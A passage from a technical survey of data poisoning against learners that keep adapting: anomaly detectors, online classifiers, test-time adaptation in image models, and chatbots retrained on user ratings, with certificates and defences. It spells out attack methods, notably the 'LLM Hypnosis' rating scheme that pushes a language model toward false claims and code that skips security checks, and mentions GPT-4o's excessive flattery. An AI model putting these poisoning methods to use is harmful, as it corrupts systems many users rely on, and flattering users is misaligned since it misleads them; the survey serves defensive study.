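- Interval alters K consecutive examples, after trying different places in the stream.
- Teach-and-Reinforce spends part of the budget on the first examples and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream.

The experiments used streams of 400 examples from an artificial data set, a spam collection and two sets of images. The learner started from a classifier trained on separate clean data. The Incremental and Interval attacks worked best against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce worked best over the whole stream. Except on the artificial data, these attacks did more damage than flipping labels or using poison designed for a learner that sees all its data at once.

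The best examples to alter depended on how the learning rate changed. When it stayed constant or shrank slowly, an attacker targeting the final model altered examples near the end, because later updates would have undone earlier changes. When it shrank in proportion to 1/t, making the first step 400 times as large as the last, the attacker altered the first examples. Attacks worked better under this schedule than under the other two.

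A classifier whose learning rate shrinks like 1/t resembles the centroid detector with unlimited memory, which was very hard to poison but started with a large stock of clean data. If the attacker can reach the early examples, the shrinking rate makes the poison harder for later data to correct. Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods in which no single model depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging all the models from the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test this.

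### Filters and the directions they leave open

A learner can also filter out suspicious examples. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) asked which filters can stop an attacker who knows the filter and wants to turn the current model θ₀ into a chosen model θ*. This attacker adds examples to the stream instead of altering existing ones.

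In the logistic update, x and y appear only as the product yx. Every accepted example therefore adds a positive multiple of its yx to the weights, and the attacker needs these additions to sum to θ* − θ₀. If the filter accepts short vectors yx that point from the current weights toward θ*, the attacker can send those, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. A filter that only limits the length of x always allows this, because it accepts short vectors in every direction.

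At the other extreme, the attack may be impossible however many examples the attacker sends. This happens when all the accepted values of yx lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) and the ray from the origin in the direction θ* − θ₀ misses it. The total change to the weights is a positive multiple of a weighted average of accepted points. Because the region is convex, it contains that average, so the change cannot point from θ₀ towards θ*.

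Slab, the best filter in the study, limits how far an example may lie from its own class's centre, measured along the line between the two classes' centres. Suppose break-ins centre on (1, 0) and harmless requests on (−1, 0), and the filter allows a distance of 0.5. It then accepts break-ins whose first measurement lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and harmless requests whose first measurement lies between −1.5 and −0.5. In both cases the first component of yx is positive, so every accepted example, poisoned or not, increases the first weight, and the attacker can never reverse it.

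If the length limit permits, the attacker can still send "break-ins" such as (0.5, 10) and make the second weight so large that the first hardly matters. The impossibility result concerns particular target models, and a classifier can become useless without reaching any of them.

In tests on breast cancer records, film reviews and two pairs of image classes, the attacker tried to reverse the model by adding 80 to 200 examples to the end of the stream. Slab could prevent this while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. Slab also did best when poison made up 10% of the stream and the attacker wanted to cause errors throughout. The lowest error rates mostly came from filters that kept 70% or 90% of the examples, because stricter filters also slowed learning from clean examples.

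Wang and colleagues built the filters from clean data that the attacker could not alter, and never updated them. A fixed filter has the same weakness under drift as a detector that accepts only points inside its original ball.

Attacks also did more damage when the learning task was harder. In an easy case, where the input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In a harder case, the input has 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example carries information about only one of them, while a poisoned example can shift all the weights slightly. With the same ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of making the classifier wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples. The tests fitted this pattern, with the fewest errors on the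 nine-dimensional breast cancer data and the most on the film reviews.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

The attackers in the 2018 study knew examples that had not yet arrived, which nobody watching live traffic could. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed this foresight. Their attacker sits between the source of the data and the learner. He sees each item as it arrives and may alter it before passing it on, but he knows neither the future items nor the distribution they come from. At every step he pays

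λ × (distance of the model from his target) + (size of the change to the item),

and he wants the smallest total cost, with later costs counting slightly less. This is more access than a visitor to the shop has, since he can alter every item, as the globally informed attacker on the Abilene network could.

One of the two methods is model predictive control, a standard technique in the car and oil industries. The attacker treats the items he has seen so far as a sample of future items and plans the next h changes. He makes only the first, observes the result, and plans again. The other method uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses each change from the current model and the incoming item. This method needs no formula for the learner's update rule.

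One test used artificial data drawn from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The learner tracked the two centres, starting from −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to hold them at −3 and 3. The table gives each method's total cost over 500 steps and the share it achieved of the reduction in cost available to an attacker with full foresight.

| Attacker | Total cost | Share of the possible saving |
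|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 | 0% |
| Greedy, one step at a time | 3,372 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Full foresight | 1,256 | 100% |

Planning therefore helped the attacker a great deal, while foresight added almost nothing. A simplified version with a single centre shows why the greedy attacker did so badly. In this version, the honest items average 1, the target is 3, the learning rate is 0.01, and the attacker's penalty at each step is ten times the squared distance from the target plus the squared change to the item. Changing an item moves the model only a hundredth as far, so a greedy attacker changes each item by only a tenth of the remaining distance. The model settles at about 1.18, with a penalty of 33 per step, compared with 40 for no attack. Holding the model at 2.82 would reduce the penalty to 3.6 per step,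 but getting it there takes large changes whose benefit comes only later.

Greedy attacks were optimal against the average-out centroid detector, where the attacker could use any point inside the ball without penalty. They are no longer optimal when the attacker is penalized for making changes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ten tests on real data, half with logistic regression and half with clustering. Model predictive control did as well as an attack with full foresight in the seven tests where it could plan 80 steps ahead. In the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning did better. The greedy attack was never much better than no attack.

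They also proved a limit on what the attacker loses by having to estimate the distribution. If C is the largest possible cost of one step, γ the discount per step and ε the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, he loses at most

γCε/(1 − γ)².

With their value γ = 0.99, the limit is 9,900Cε. But an attack's total cost can't exceed 100C, so the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. Their version for finite data sets would require roughly 13,600 observations per distinct item, but they gave the attacker only 1,000 in total. The evidence that attackers can do without foresight therefore comes from the experiments, which drew items at random from fixed data sets. If the data drifted, past items would be a poorer guide to future ones.

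### Certificates

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the damage possible, while a certificate proves an upper bound that no permitted attack can exceed. Most certificates for poisoning apply to a fixed set of training data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region that must contain the model's parameters after each training step, whatever the attacker does within his budget. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies anything false, but incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a safe model because the region can be wider than necessary. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method that is both sound and complete for standard training procedures.

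*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) notes that an attacker who adapts during learning can do at least as much as one who fixes his plan in advance, because he can always follow a fixed plan. But he can do no more than an attacker who knew the whole stream beforehand. A certificate that covers every permitted change to a known data set therefore also covers adaptive changes to it. A live stream is harder because the defender wants a guarantee before the honest data have arrived, and for a learner that may run indefinitely.

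Bose and colleagues guarantee an upper bound on long-run average damage. The bound holds for any function λ of the model, so the task is to find a λ that makes the bound small. They use quadratic functions because these make the maximum over models and attacks easier to calculate.

The case of a one-dimensional mean can be done by hand. Let the honest data have mean 0 and variance s², let hostile points lie between −1 and 1, and let the update be θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. The damage is the squared error θ². With λ(θ) = θ²/η, the attacker does best to send 1 or −1, whichever is on the same side as θ. The quantity to maximise becomes

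(1 − η)(2ν|θ| − θ²) + η[ν + (1 − ν)s²].

It is largest at |θ| = ν, which gives the certificate

(1 − η)ν² + η[ν + (1 − ν)s²].

For ν = 0.05, η = 0.001 and honest data spread evenly from −1 to 1, this bound is 0.00286. An attacker who sends 1 every time causes an average squared error of 0.00268, so an adaptive strategy can do no more than 7% better.

Under the same model, random noise looks doubtful as a defence, although it reduced the error in the 20-dimensional tests by Bose and colleagues. An attacker who sees every step can subtract the noise and carry on the same attack, so the noise only adds to the squared error. In Bose and colleagues' own formula for the mean, noise appears only in a term that raises the certificate. Noise may have helped in their tests because the simulated attacker was not the worst possible one.

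### The certificate for linear classifiers

For classifiers, Bose and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − θ·z), where z = yx has length at most 1. The learner shrinks its weights slightly at every step and adds ηz only if θ·z ≤ 1:

θ′ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if θ·z ≤ 1, and θ′ = (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

The shrinkage keeps the length of θ below 1/σ, so the attacker cannot make the weights arbitrarily large. But the condition works like an on/off switch for each example, which makes the maximum hard to compute. For the attacker's example, the certificate uses the larger of two bounds, one with the switch on and one with it off. For honest examples, it lets the switch take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces the remaining products with linear limits. These simplifications can only raise the bound, so the certificate stays valid but may be looser than necessary.

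They tested it on three image collections, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. A pretrained network first reduced each picture to about 30 numbers. An online learner's future data is unknown, so they chose η and σ on related tasks. For example, they used other pairs of digits to choose the values for a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Three kinds of attack always caused less damage than the certified limit.

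The true worst case lies between the measured damage and the certificate, but it is hard to tell where. The attacks either flipped labels or followed the gradient of the loss for one or a few steps. An attacker who planned ahead, like the one in the study by Zhang and colleagues, would have been a harder test. The hinge loss exceeds 1 on every misclassified example and equals 1 everywhere if all the weights are zero, so a certificate above 1 gives no useful limit on the error rate.

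They also applied the method to reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers and help developers train it. Ratings often come from the public, so some raters may be hostile. Using a linear model of the helpfulness and correctness scores in a public data set, they found that choosing η and σ poorly made the learner much more vulnerable to attack. The certificate does not cover deep networks, which they leave to future work.

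### Comparison with the centroid bound

Kloft and Laskov first proved which attack was best and then calculated its effect. Bose and colleagues use an inequality that holds for all attack strategies, so they can analyze learners whose best attack is unknown, though with somewhat less precision.

| | Kloft and Laskov | Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Centroid detector | Weighted mean, linear classifiers |
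| Damage | Shift towards one target | Squared error or hinge loss |
| Hostile points | Inside a ball that moves with the centre | In a fixed set |
| When the bound holds | After any number of points | As a long-run average |
| Form of the result | A short formula | A number found by optimisation |
| Honest data | Fixed distribution | Fixed distribution |

The later work doesn't cover the case where a detector rejects honest data, which Kloft and Laskov handled with a limit on false positives. It also requires more knowledge of the honest data, because the classifier's certificate uses a whole sample of honest examples, while the ν/(1 − ν) limit requires only their mean.

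Both bounds assume that honest data do not drift and that hostile points arrive at random at a constant rate. An attacker who supplies 5% of a month's traffic could instead send it all in one day and account for about 61% of that day's requests. The 2018 experiments showed that timing can matter a great deal, but neither bound covers an attacker who chooses when to send points.

### Results from 2026

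In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study a learner that receives a sequence of data sets, called tasks, and cannot go back to earlier ones. The learner fits each new data set with a penalty for moving away from its previous model. Hu and Duan ask whether a suitable penalty can guarantee that the model still converges to the best one.

No penalty can guarantee this in general if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts their data systematically, even when each change is limited in size. This doesn't contradict the certificates, which guarantee only that the damage stays bounded. Similarly, the centroid detector stays displaced as long as the attacker keeps sending his share of the traffic.

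Hu and Duan find a defence for cases where the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks, however long the sequence. A large jump in the model may mean that the newest task is poisoned, but it may also mean that training on a clean task is undoing earlier damage. Their test combines the two latest updates to cancel the influence of everything before them, then rejects the suspicious task. A different defence works against frequent but limited noise that averages to zero, by choosing the penalty so that the model relies less on the features the attacker can exploit most.

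*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) allows any amount of hostile data but assumes every label is correct. For example, the attacker might choose which requests the shop receives, while reliable staff label them. The classifier may decline to answer, which counts against it only on honest inputs, whereas wrong answers always count. The other main assumption is that some rule in the class the learner considers would label everything correctly.

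The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and measures how much these rules disagree. For each new input, it calculates how much disagreement would remain after each possible label. It abstains if both amounts are large, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more disagreement. A mistake then reduces the measured disagreement by at least a quarter. As long as the labels are correct, hostile inputs cannot make the learner discard the true rule.

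If the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs, then over T rounds, even against an adaptive attacker, it makes at most

d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3)

mistakes, with at most two abstentions on honest inputs on average. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For a straight-line boundary between two measurements, d is 3. Over a million rounds, that classifier would make at most 144 mistakes, even if nearly all its inputs were hostile.

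The guarantee is much weaker if the learner does not know the honest distribution. Against an attacker who fixes his inputs in advance, mistakes and needless abstentions can each be on the order of √(dT), or about 1,700 in the same example, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do substantially better in general. Their bounds for linear classifiers against adaptive attackers contain an extra term that grows like p⁵(ln T)⁵, where p is the number of measurements. With two measurements and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million, which exceeds the number of rounds, so the guarantee is useful only for far longer streams.

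## Neural networks that keep adapting after release

The classifiers described above need someone to label each example. An image classifier in use rarely gets labels, but it often receives images taken in conditions that its training pictures did not cover, such as fog or a dirty lens. Test-time adaptation methods adjust a released model to such conditions using only the unlabelled images it receives. Language models can also change after release, when their developers retrain them on users' ratings of their answers. Outsiders have some influence over both kinds of model, but many published attacks assume access that no ordinary user has.

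### How an image model adjusts itself

Most methods use batch normalisation, a step between the layers of a neural network that puts their signals on a common scale. A layer measures many features of each image, such as the strength of its edges. For one such feature, let hᵢ be the value for image i in a batch of m images. The normalisation step computes the batch's mean and variance,

μ = (h₁ + … + hₘ)/m and σ² = [(h₁ − μ)² + … + (hₘ − μ)²]/m,

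and passes zᵢ = (hᵢ − μ)/σ on to the next layer. A conventional model keeps the values of μ and σ from its training. An adapting model computes them again from each new batch.

Suppose edge strength averaged 10 during training, with a standard deviation of 2, and fog lowers the average to 6 and the standard deviation to 1. A picture with a value of 7 has fairly strong edges for a foggy day. Normalizing it with the training statistics gives (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, so the next layer receives the signal for weak edges. Normalizing it with the foggy-day statistics gives (7 − 6)/1 = 1, the same signal that a value of 12 would have produced in training.

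But every image now affects the result for every other image in the batch. If an attacker supplies 10 of 200 images, each with a value of 26, the mean rises from 6 to 7 and the standard deviation from 1 to about 4.5. The signal for a legitimate image with a value of 7 then falls from 1 to 0, although the attacker hasn't changed that image.

Instead of starting afresh with each batch, a model can keep a running mean,

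μₜ = (1 − ρ)μₜ₋₁ + ρbₜ,

where bₜ is the mean of batch t and ρ is a small weight. This is the exponentially weighted mean of the average-out detector, with 1/ρ batches in place of n points. If a share ν of every batch lies a distance s above the honest mean, each batch mean is νs too high. Starting from the honest mean, the running mean after t batches is too high by

νs[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵗ].

With the numbers above and ρ = 0.1, the error is 0.1 after one batch and 0.95 after 29. It approaches 1, which is the error after a single batch without averaging. The running mean therefore slows the attacker without lowering the limit. It also makes the damage last longer, because honest users keep getting distorted results for several batches after he stops, whereas without averaging his images affect only the batch they are in. Unlike a centroid detector, the model has no radius beyond which it rejects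 a value, so s depends only on how extreme a value an image can produce.

Many methods also adjust some of the network's weights. TENT, one of the most common, lowers the entropy of the predictions,

−Σ qₖ ln qₖ,

where qₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, so the adjustment favours whichever answer was already ahead. This is online gradient descent with the model's own guesses in place of labels, and it can turn a hesitant mistake into a confident one.

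### An attacker who sees the whole batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker's images can change a model's predictions for other people's images in the same batch. In most of the experiments, the attacker picked one of those other images and a wrong label for it, then adjusted his own images until the model gave the chosen image that label. The attack relied only on the shared batch statistics, so the attacker didn't need to know which adaptation method the model used.

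The tests used batches of 200 images from standard collections of artificially corrupted photographs. On ImageNet-C, attacks using 10 hostile images, or 5% of the batch, succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller pictures and ten classes, attacks succeeded in about a quarter of trials when 5% of the batch was hostile, and in 83% to 93% when 20% was. When the attacker aimed instead to cause errors in general, making 10% of the batch hostile raised TENT's error rate on benign ImageNet-C images from 45% to 75%.

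These small shares depend on the attacker knowing the model's current weights and being able to read everyone else's images before he finishes his own. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as the attacker. An ordinary user of a shared service would not have this access.

### Attackers with less access

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), Cong and colleagues used their own substitute model to prepare poisoned images. Ten of these images cut the performance of one adapting model by 34%. But in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), Su, Li and colleagues point out that all the poisoned images arrived before any unpoisoned ones, and they argue that assumptions like this make the danger look greater than it is.

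The attacker proposed by Su and colleagues knows only the model's original weights, which are often public. He keeps a copy and updates it using the answers to his queries, so it roughly follows the changing model. He submits his images in separate batches between the honest ones, so they do harm through the weight updates rather than through shared batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, this raised TENT's error from 20% to 74%, compared with 44% for a model that never adapted. The error of two more cautious methods, CoTTA and ROID, rose by less than five percentage points.

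In these tests, however, half of the images were malicious, and few users of a busy service could supply that large a share. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, about ten times the change that Wu and colleagues call almost imperceptible.

In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) used the same kind of access to create a backdoor in a clean model while it was in use. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong label only to images that carry a trigger, such as a patch on an object in front of someone else's camera. He never sees those images, but his own must be in the same batch. When he supplied half of each batch, the model gave the chosen label to 79% to 96% of triggered CIFAR-10-C images, compared with about 3% without an attack. When his share varied between 10% and 50% but was usually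 near 10%, the average success rate fell to about 38%. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who watched only for a surge in one label would probably miss the attack.

The attack closest to ordinary use needs no knowledge of the model and no altered images. In *R.I.P.* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), the attacker submits labelled pictures, notes which ones the model gets wrong, and submits those again. Many adaptation methods train on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of each picture, which spreads a wrong answer to similar pictures. One method's error rate on a 100-class dataset rose from 29% to 47%, but on ImageNet-C no method's error rate rose by more than a tenth of its original value. The attacker supplied all of the model's input for 500 rounds of 64 images, which is an unusual degree of control.

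| Study | What the attacker needs | Hostile share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | current weights, other users' images | 5% | 93–99% success, ImageNet-C |
| Wu and colleagues | current weights, other users' images | 20% | 83–93% success, CIFAR-10-C |
| Su and colleagues | original weights, answers to his own queries | 50% | TENT's error rises from 20% to 74%, CIFAR-10-C |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | original weights, a trigger in victims' images | 50% | 79–96% success, CIFAR-10-C |
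| Nguyen and Nguyen | original weights, a trigger in victims' images | 10–50%, mostly near 10% | about 38% success, CIFAR-10-C |
| Hoang and colleagues | labelled images, answers to his own queries | 100% | error rises by 0–64% of its original value |

All four groups used research datasets, and the shared service that the attacker exploits is hypothetical. None of them names a commercial product that adapts this way.

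### Defences for adapting image models

One remedy is to mix the statistics from training with those of the new batch:

μ = τμ_train + (1 − τ)μ_batch.

This resembles the penalty that tied the shop's detector to a trusted starting value. At τ = 0.6, both the attacker's push on the mean and the legitimate adjustment shrink to 40% of their full size. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted images barely fell until τ exceeded 0.6, so a partial adjustment seems to give most of the benefit. When they combined this setting with a base model trained to resist small changes to its input, attacks using 10% hostile images succeeded only about 20% of the time on ImageNet-C. Attacks using a larger share of hostile images could still often succeed.

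In *MedBN* (2024), Park, Hwang and colleagues replaced the batch mean with the median and reported much better robustness. Nguyen and Nguyen nevertheless attacked this defense with 72% to 84% success. Half of their images were hostile, which is the median's breakdown point, so the result is little evidence of how well the median would do against a smaller share.

A model can also average its weights over time, as CoTTA does. Su and colleagues combined this with ignoring uncertain predictions and training on altered copies of the images. Together, the three measures brought the error under attack back to about 20%, the level without an attack. But averaging mainly removes pushes that cancel out. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack fell to 13% against averaged weights, then recovered to 41% when they blurred, cropped or flipped the hostile images to make the pushes more consistent. If each update gets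 a weight of 0.001, the average needs about 3,000 updates to absorb 95% of a steady change, so a short test can make this defence look stronger than it is.

Ignoring uncertain predictions did not stop their attack either, because the model was more certain about the attack images than about ordinary ones. *SAFER*, a defence proposed in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), worked against images prepared without regard to it but collapsed against an attack designed to defeat it. Koh and colleagues had found the same weakness in defences that filter training data.

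### Language models that learn from ratings

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the developer periodically trains the model on these ratings, one user's ratings can affect the answers everyone receives. The user cannot write the training answers, since they all come from the model, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this limit in *LLM Hypnosis*.

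Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. When the false one appears, he gives it a thumbs-up, and when the true one appears, a thumbs-down. The random choice matters because of how the training works. Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, a method that compares an answer's probability under the new model with its probability under the old one:

r = ln[p_new(answer | prompt) / p_old(answer | prompt)].

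Training raises r for liked answers and lowers it for disliked ones. If the old model gave the false answer half the time, r can rise to ln 2, or 0.69. If it gave that answer 99% of the time, r could rise by only 0.01, so the ratings would barely change the model. If the false answer almost never appeared, the attacker would have no false answers to reward.

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile and the rest came from a public collection of feedback. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a wag. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests. The attack raised this to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to his prompts. The test questions did not mention the random choice, so the effect had spread beyond the attacker's own conversations. A short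 test of general knowledge showed no meaningful loss of ability.

| What the attacker promoted | False or unsafe choice in multiple-choice tests | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | rose from 5% to 51–65% | none |
| False financial news | rose from 34% to 81% | none |
| Code that skips a security check | rose to 53% | unsafe code in 60% of answers |

The right-hand column matters most because people usually ask chatbots open questions. With 200 hostile ratings, the attack changed how the model wrote code but not what it said about the animal or the news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, the attack produced false statements in only 16% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do, such as writing careless code, than to overturn what it has learned about the world.

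DPO, another training method, gave much weaker results: 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

For the false news, the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. Mixing 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 honest ones still produced a 73% success rate in multiple-choice tests. Honest data pull a poisoned centroid detector back, but Hillel and colleagues think most honest ratings don't counteract this attack because they concern other subjects. If so, a developer cannot rely on having many users to dilute an attack on a topic that few of them ask about.

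### What an ordinary user could do

An attacker could realistically get the access this attack requires. Zephyr gave the false statement in 68% of trials, so one person could collect 200 thumbs-up in about 300 conversations over a few days. It is less certain that the rest of the attack would work in practice. Hillel and colleagues assembled the ratings themselves to simulate an attacker and did not try to change a commercial chatbot. A developer might limit how many ratings it uses from one account or discard groups of nearly identical prompts.

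Users can give harmful feedback without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. Training on that feedback would reinforce the rule-breaking, whether or not the user intended it.

There is some evidence that deployed chatbots learn from their users. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of excessive flattery by GPT-4o as an example of a developer updating its models with user feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) cites an earlier case, BlenderBot 3, which its developers described in 2022 as a deployed chatbot that "continually learns". Both cases are evidence of how the products learn, not of a successful attack on them.

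Other developers use ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, describes systems that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. The developers found these predictions unsuitable to train on directly, even without an attacker. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so such training would have encouraged flattery. They now use the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. This probably weakens an attack through ratings, but false answers that hostile users had praised could still move up the ranking.

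## Telling an attack from a genuine change in the data

When a chatbot's ratings suddenly favour one kind of answer, its developer has to decide whether users' tastes have changed or someone is manipulating the ratings. The shop faces the same decision when its requests grow longer, because an attacker can make adversarial drift look like genuine concept drift.

### Two histories with the same data

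Suppose the shop's log shows that, for a week, nine requests in ten still average 80 characters, while the tenth has 118. The next week, the longer requests have 123. The shop may have added filters to its search page, which a tenth of its visitors use, choosing more options as they get used to them. The detector should then raise its limit of 120, or it will soon flag these customers. If instead the site hasn't changed and an attacker is sending the long requests to prepare for a break-in, the limit should stay where it is. The log is the same in both cases, so a program that reads only the log has to treat them alike.

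This is true of any program, including one that makes random choices. Let δ be the total variation distance between the streams that an honest change produces and those that an attack produces, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any one event. Adapting to the stream is such an event, so

Pr(adapt | honest change) − Pr(adapt | attack) ≤ δ.

If the attacker imitates the change perfectly, δ is zero and the learner is as likely to follow the attack as the honest change. If δ is 0.1, a learner that follows 95% of honest changes of this kind also follows at least 85% of the attacks. Recording more about each request, such as the sender's network address, helps only if the attacker finds the added details hard to imitate.

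The shop can still weigh the risks. Let p be the probability that a change is an attack, L_A the loss from learning from an attack, and L_H the loss from ignoring an honest change. Adapting is the better choice if

p·L_A < (1 − p)·L_H.

If a break-in would cost $50,000 and a week of wrongly flagged customers would cost $1,000, the shop should adapt only if p, the probability of an attack, is below about 2%. But when both explanations predict the same data, the shop cannot work out p from the data. An attacker who knows that the detector will adapt is also more likely to attack.

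An attacker who controls only a tenth of the requests cannot fake a change that affects every customer. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, assume that attacks come and go and usually make up a small part of the data, while genuine drift becomes more and more prominent. But genuine drift can also start small. In what they call gradual drift, a new kind of data replaces the old by making up a steadily rising share of the stream. If the transition takes 30 days, the new data make up less than 10% of the stream for the first three days, and an attacker with a tenth of the traffic could have produced them. A learner that waited for the new data to become a majority would wait 15 days.

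### Voting by models from separate time slices

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, relied on attacks being brief. They divided a long recording of network traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a separate anomaly detector on each. An attack that lasted an afternoon would contaminate only one or two of these detectors, and the rest would still flag it. They then tested each packet, a small unit of network traffic, against all the slice models and computed

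score = share of slice models that flag the packet.

Their preferred version gives more weight to models trained on more packets. They discarded packets that scored above a threshold V and trained the final detector on the rest. If an attack has contaminated a share q of the models and all the others flag it, its score is 1 − q. With V = 0.35, the vote removes the attack if it has contaminated less than 65% of the models.

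They tested this on 500 hours of traffic from three servers, using a detector called Anagram that learns which short byte sequences occur in normal packets. Without the vote, Anagram detected none of the attacks in the test data, because its training data contained similar attacks. With the vote, it detected all of them, with a false positive rate between 0.10% and 0.34%. A second detector, Payl, improved less, reaching detection rates between 61% and 87%.

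These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the slice length and threshold that gave the best detection, and the recorded attacks were of only four kinds, all aimed at the same forum software. But in a follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues set both values automatically from the traffic and still detected 93% of the attacks on one server and 100% on another.

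A persistent attacker can poison enough of the models to outvote the clean ones. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice of the training data, and into the data for the final detector, Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%.

The follow-up also turned the method into an online learner that keeps 25 slice models, covering about 75 hours, and replaces the oldest with each new one. On traffic recorded months later, a detector that never updated flagged about 7% of packets. The updating version also raised more alarms at first, but the share of packets it flagged fell back below 1% as it learned the new traffic.

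If the slices count equally and V is 0.35, a new kind of request, whether from a customer or an attacker, passes the vote once 17 of the 25 models accept it, which takes about two days. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a long-lasting attack that slowly pollutes most of the models. They add that the attacker would have to know, guess or find by trial and error how fast the system adapts.

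Kloft and Laskov also object that an attacker who knows the slice models can craft points that all of them accept, and each new model then learns from them. They did not test this, but they regard Anagram and Payl as special cases of centroid detection, so their own attack is a natural way to model this one.

In the shop, suppose 25 slice models each accept requests up to 120 characters, and the attacker supplies a tenth of the traffic. He sends requests of exactly 120 characters, which pass every model. Each new slice then averages 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 120 = 84 characters, and after 75 hours every model accepts up to 124. He then sends 124 characters, and the average rises to 84.4 and stops there. A detector without slices has the same ceiling, so the vote delays this attacker but doesn't limit how far he can raise the average.

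### Help from other sites

Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites counter long-lasting attacks by sharing models of the traffic they have rejected. A site then removes training data that its own vote accepted but that matches another site's model of abnormal traffic. In their tests, only one of the three servers was poisoned, and sharing raised its detection rate from about 45–52% to 100%.

The researchers compared two ways to repair the poisoned model. Deleting the shared byte sequences from it took less than half a minute but increased the false positive rate to about double or more, because traffic that is abnormal at one site may be normal at another. Retesting the training packets and rebuilding the model took 11 to 33 minutes and kept the false positive rate at or below its earlier level. With either method, a dishonest partner could report another site's legitimate traffic as abnormal,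 a problem the researchers set aside.

Sharing worked in these tests because the poisoned data contained the attack itself. The shop's attacker instead sends harmless requests of 118 characters, which other sites have little reason to report.

A shadow server has a similar limitation. It is a closely monitored copy of the real server that runs suspicious requests to see whether they do damage. It can be very slow and still practical, because it handles only the requests that the detector flags. If it is 44 times slower than the real server and the detector's false positive rate is 0.1%, the average response time rises by only 4.3%. But the shadow server would correctly find the attacker's long requests harmless, and if the poisoned detector later accepted a request that was a real break-in, the shadow server would never receive it.

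### Testing new data on trusted examples

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed measuring how each new example affects a learner before keeping it in the training set. They studied SpamBayes, a filter that scores words by how often they appear in spam and in legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. Users correctly mark these messages as spam, so checking the labels would not help, and the filter learns to treat the words as signs of spam. One version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when 1% of the training messages came from the attacker.

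Their defence, reject on negative impact (RONI), trains the filter on a small set of messages T, then again on T with the new message Q added. It compares the two filters on a set V of messages whose correct labels are known:

impact of Q = errors on V with Q − errors on V without Q.

The defender averages this impact over several random choices of T and V, and discards Q if the average is too large. In the first test, T had 20 messages and V had 50. Every kind of dictionary message caused an average of at least 6.8 extra errors on legitimate mail, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4, so a threshold between these values separated them perfectly.

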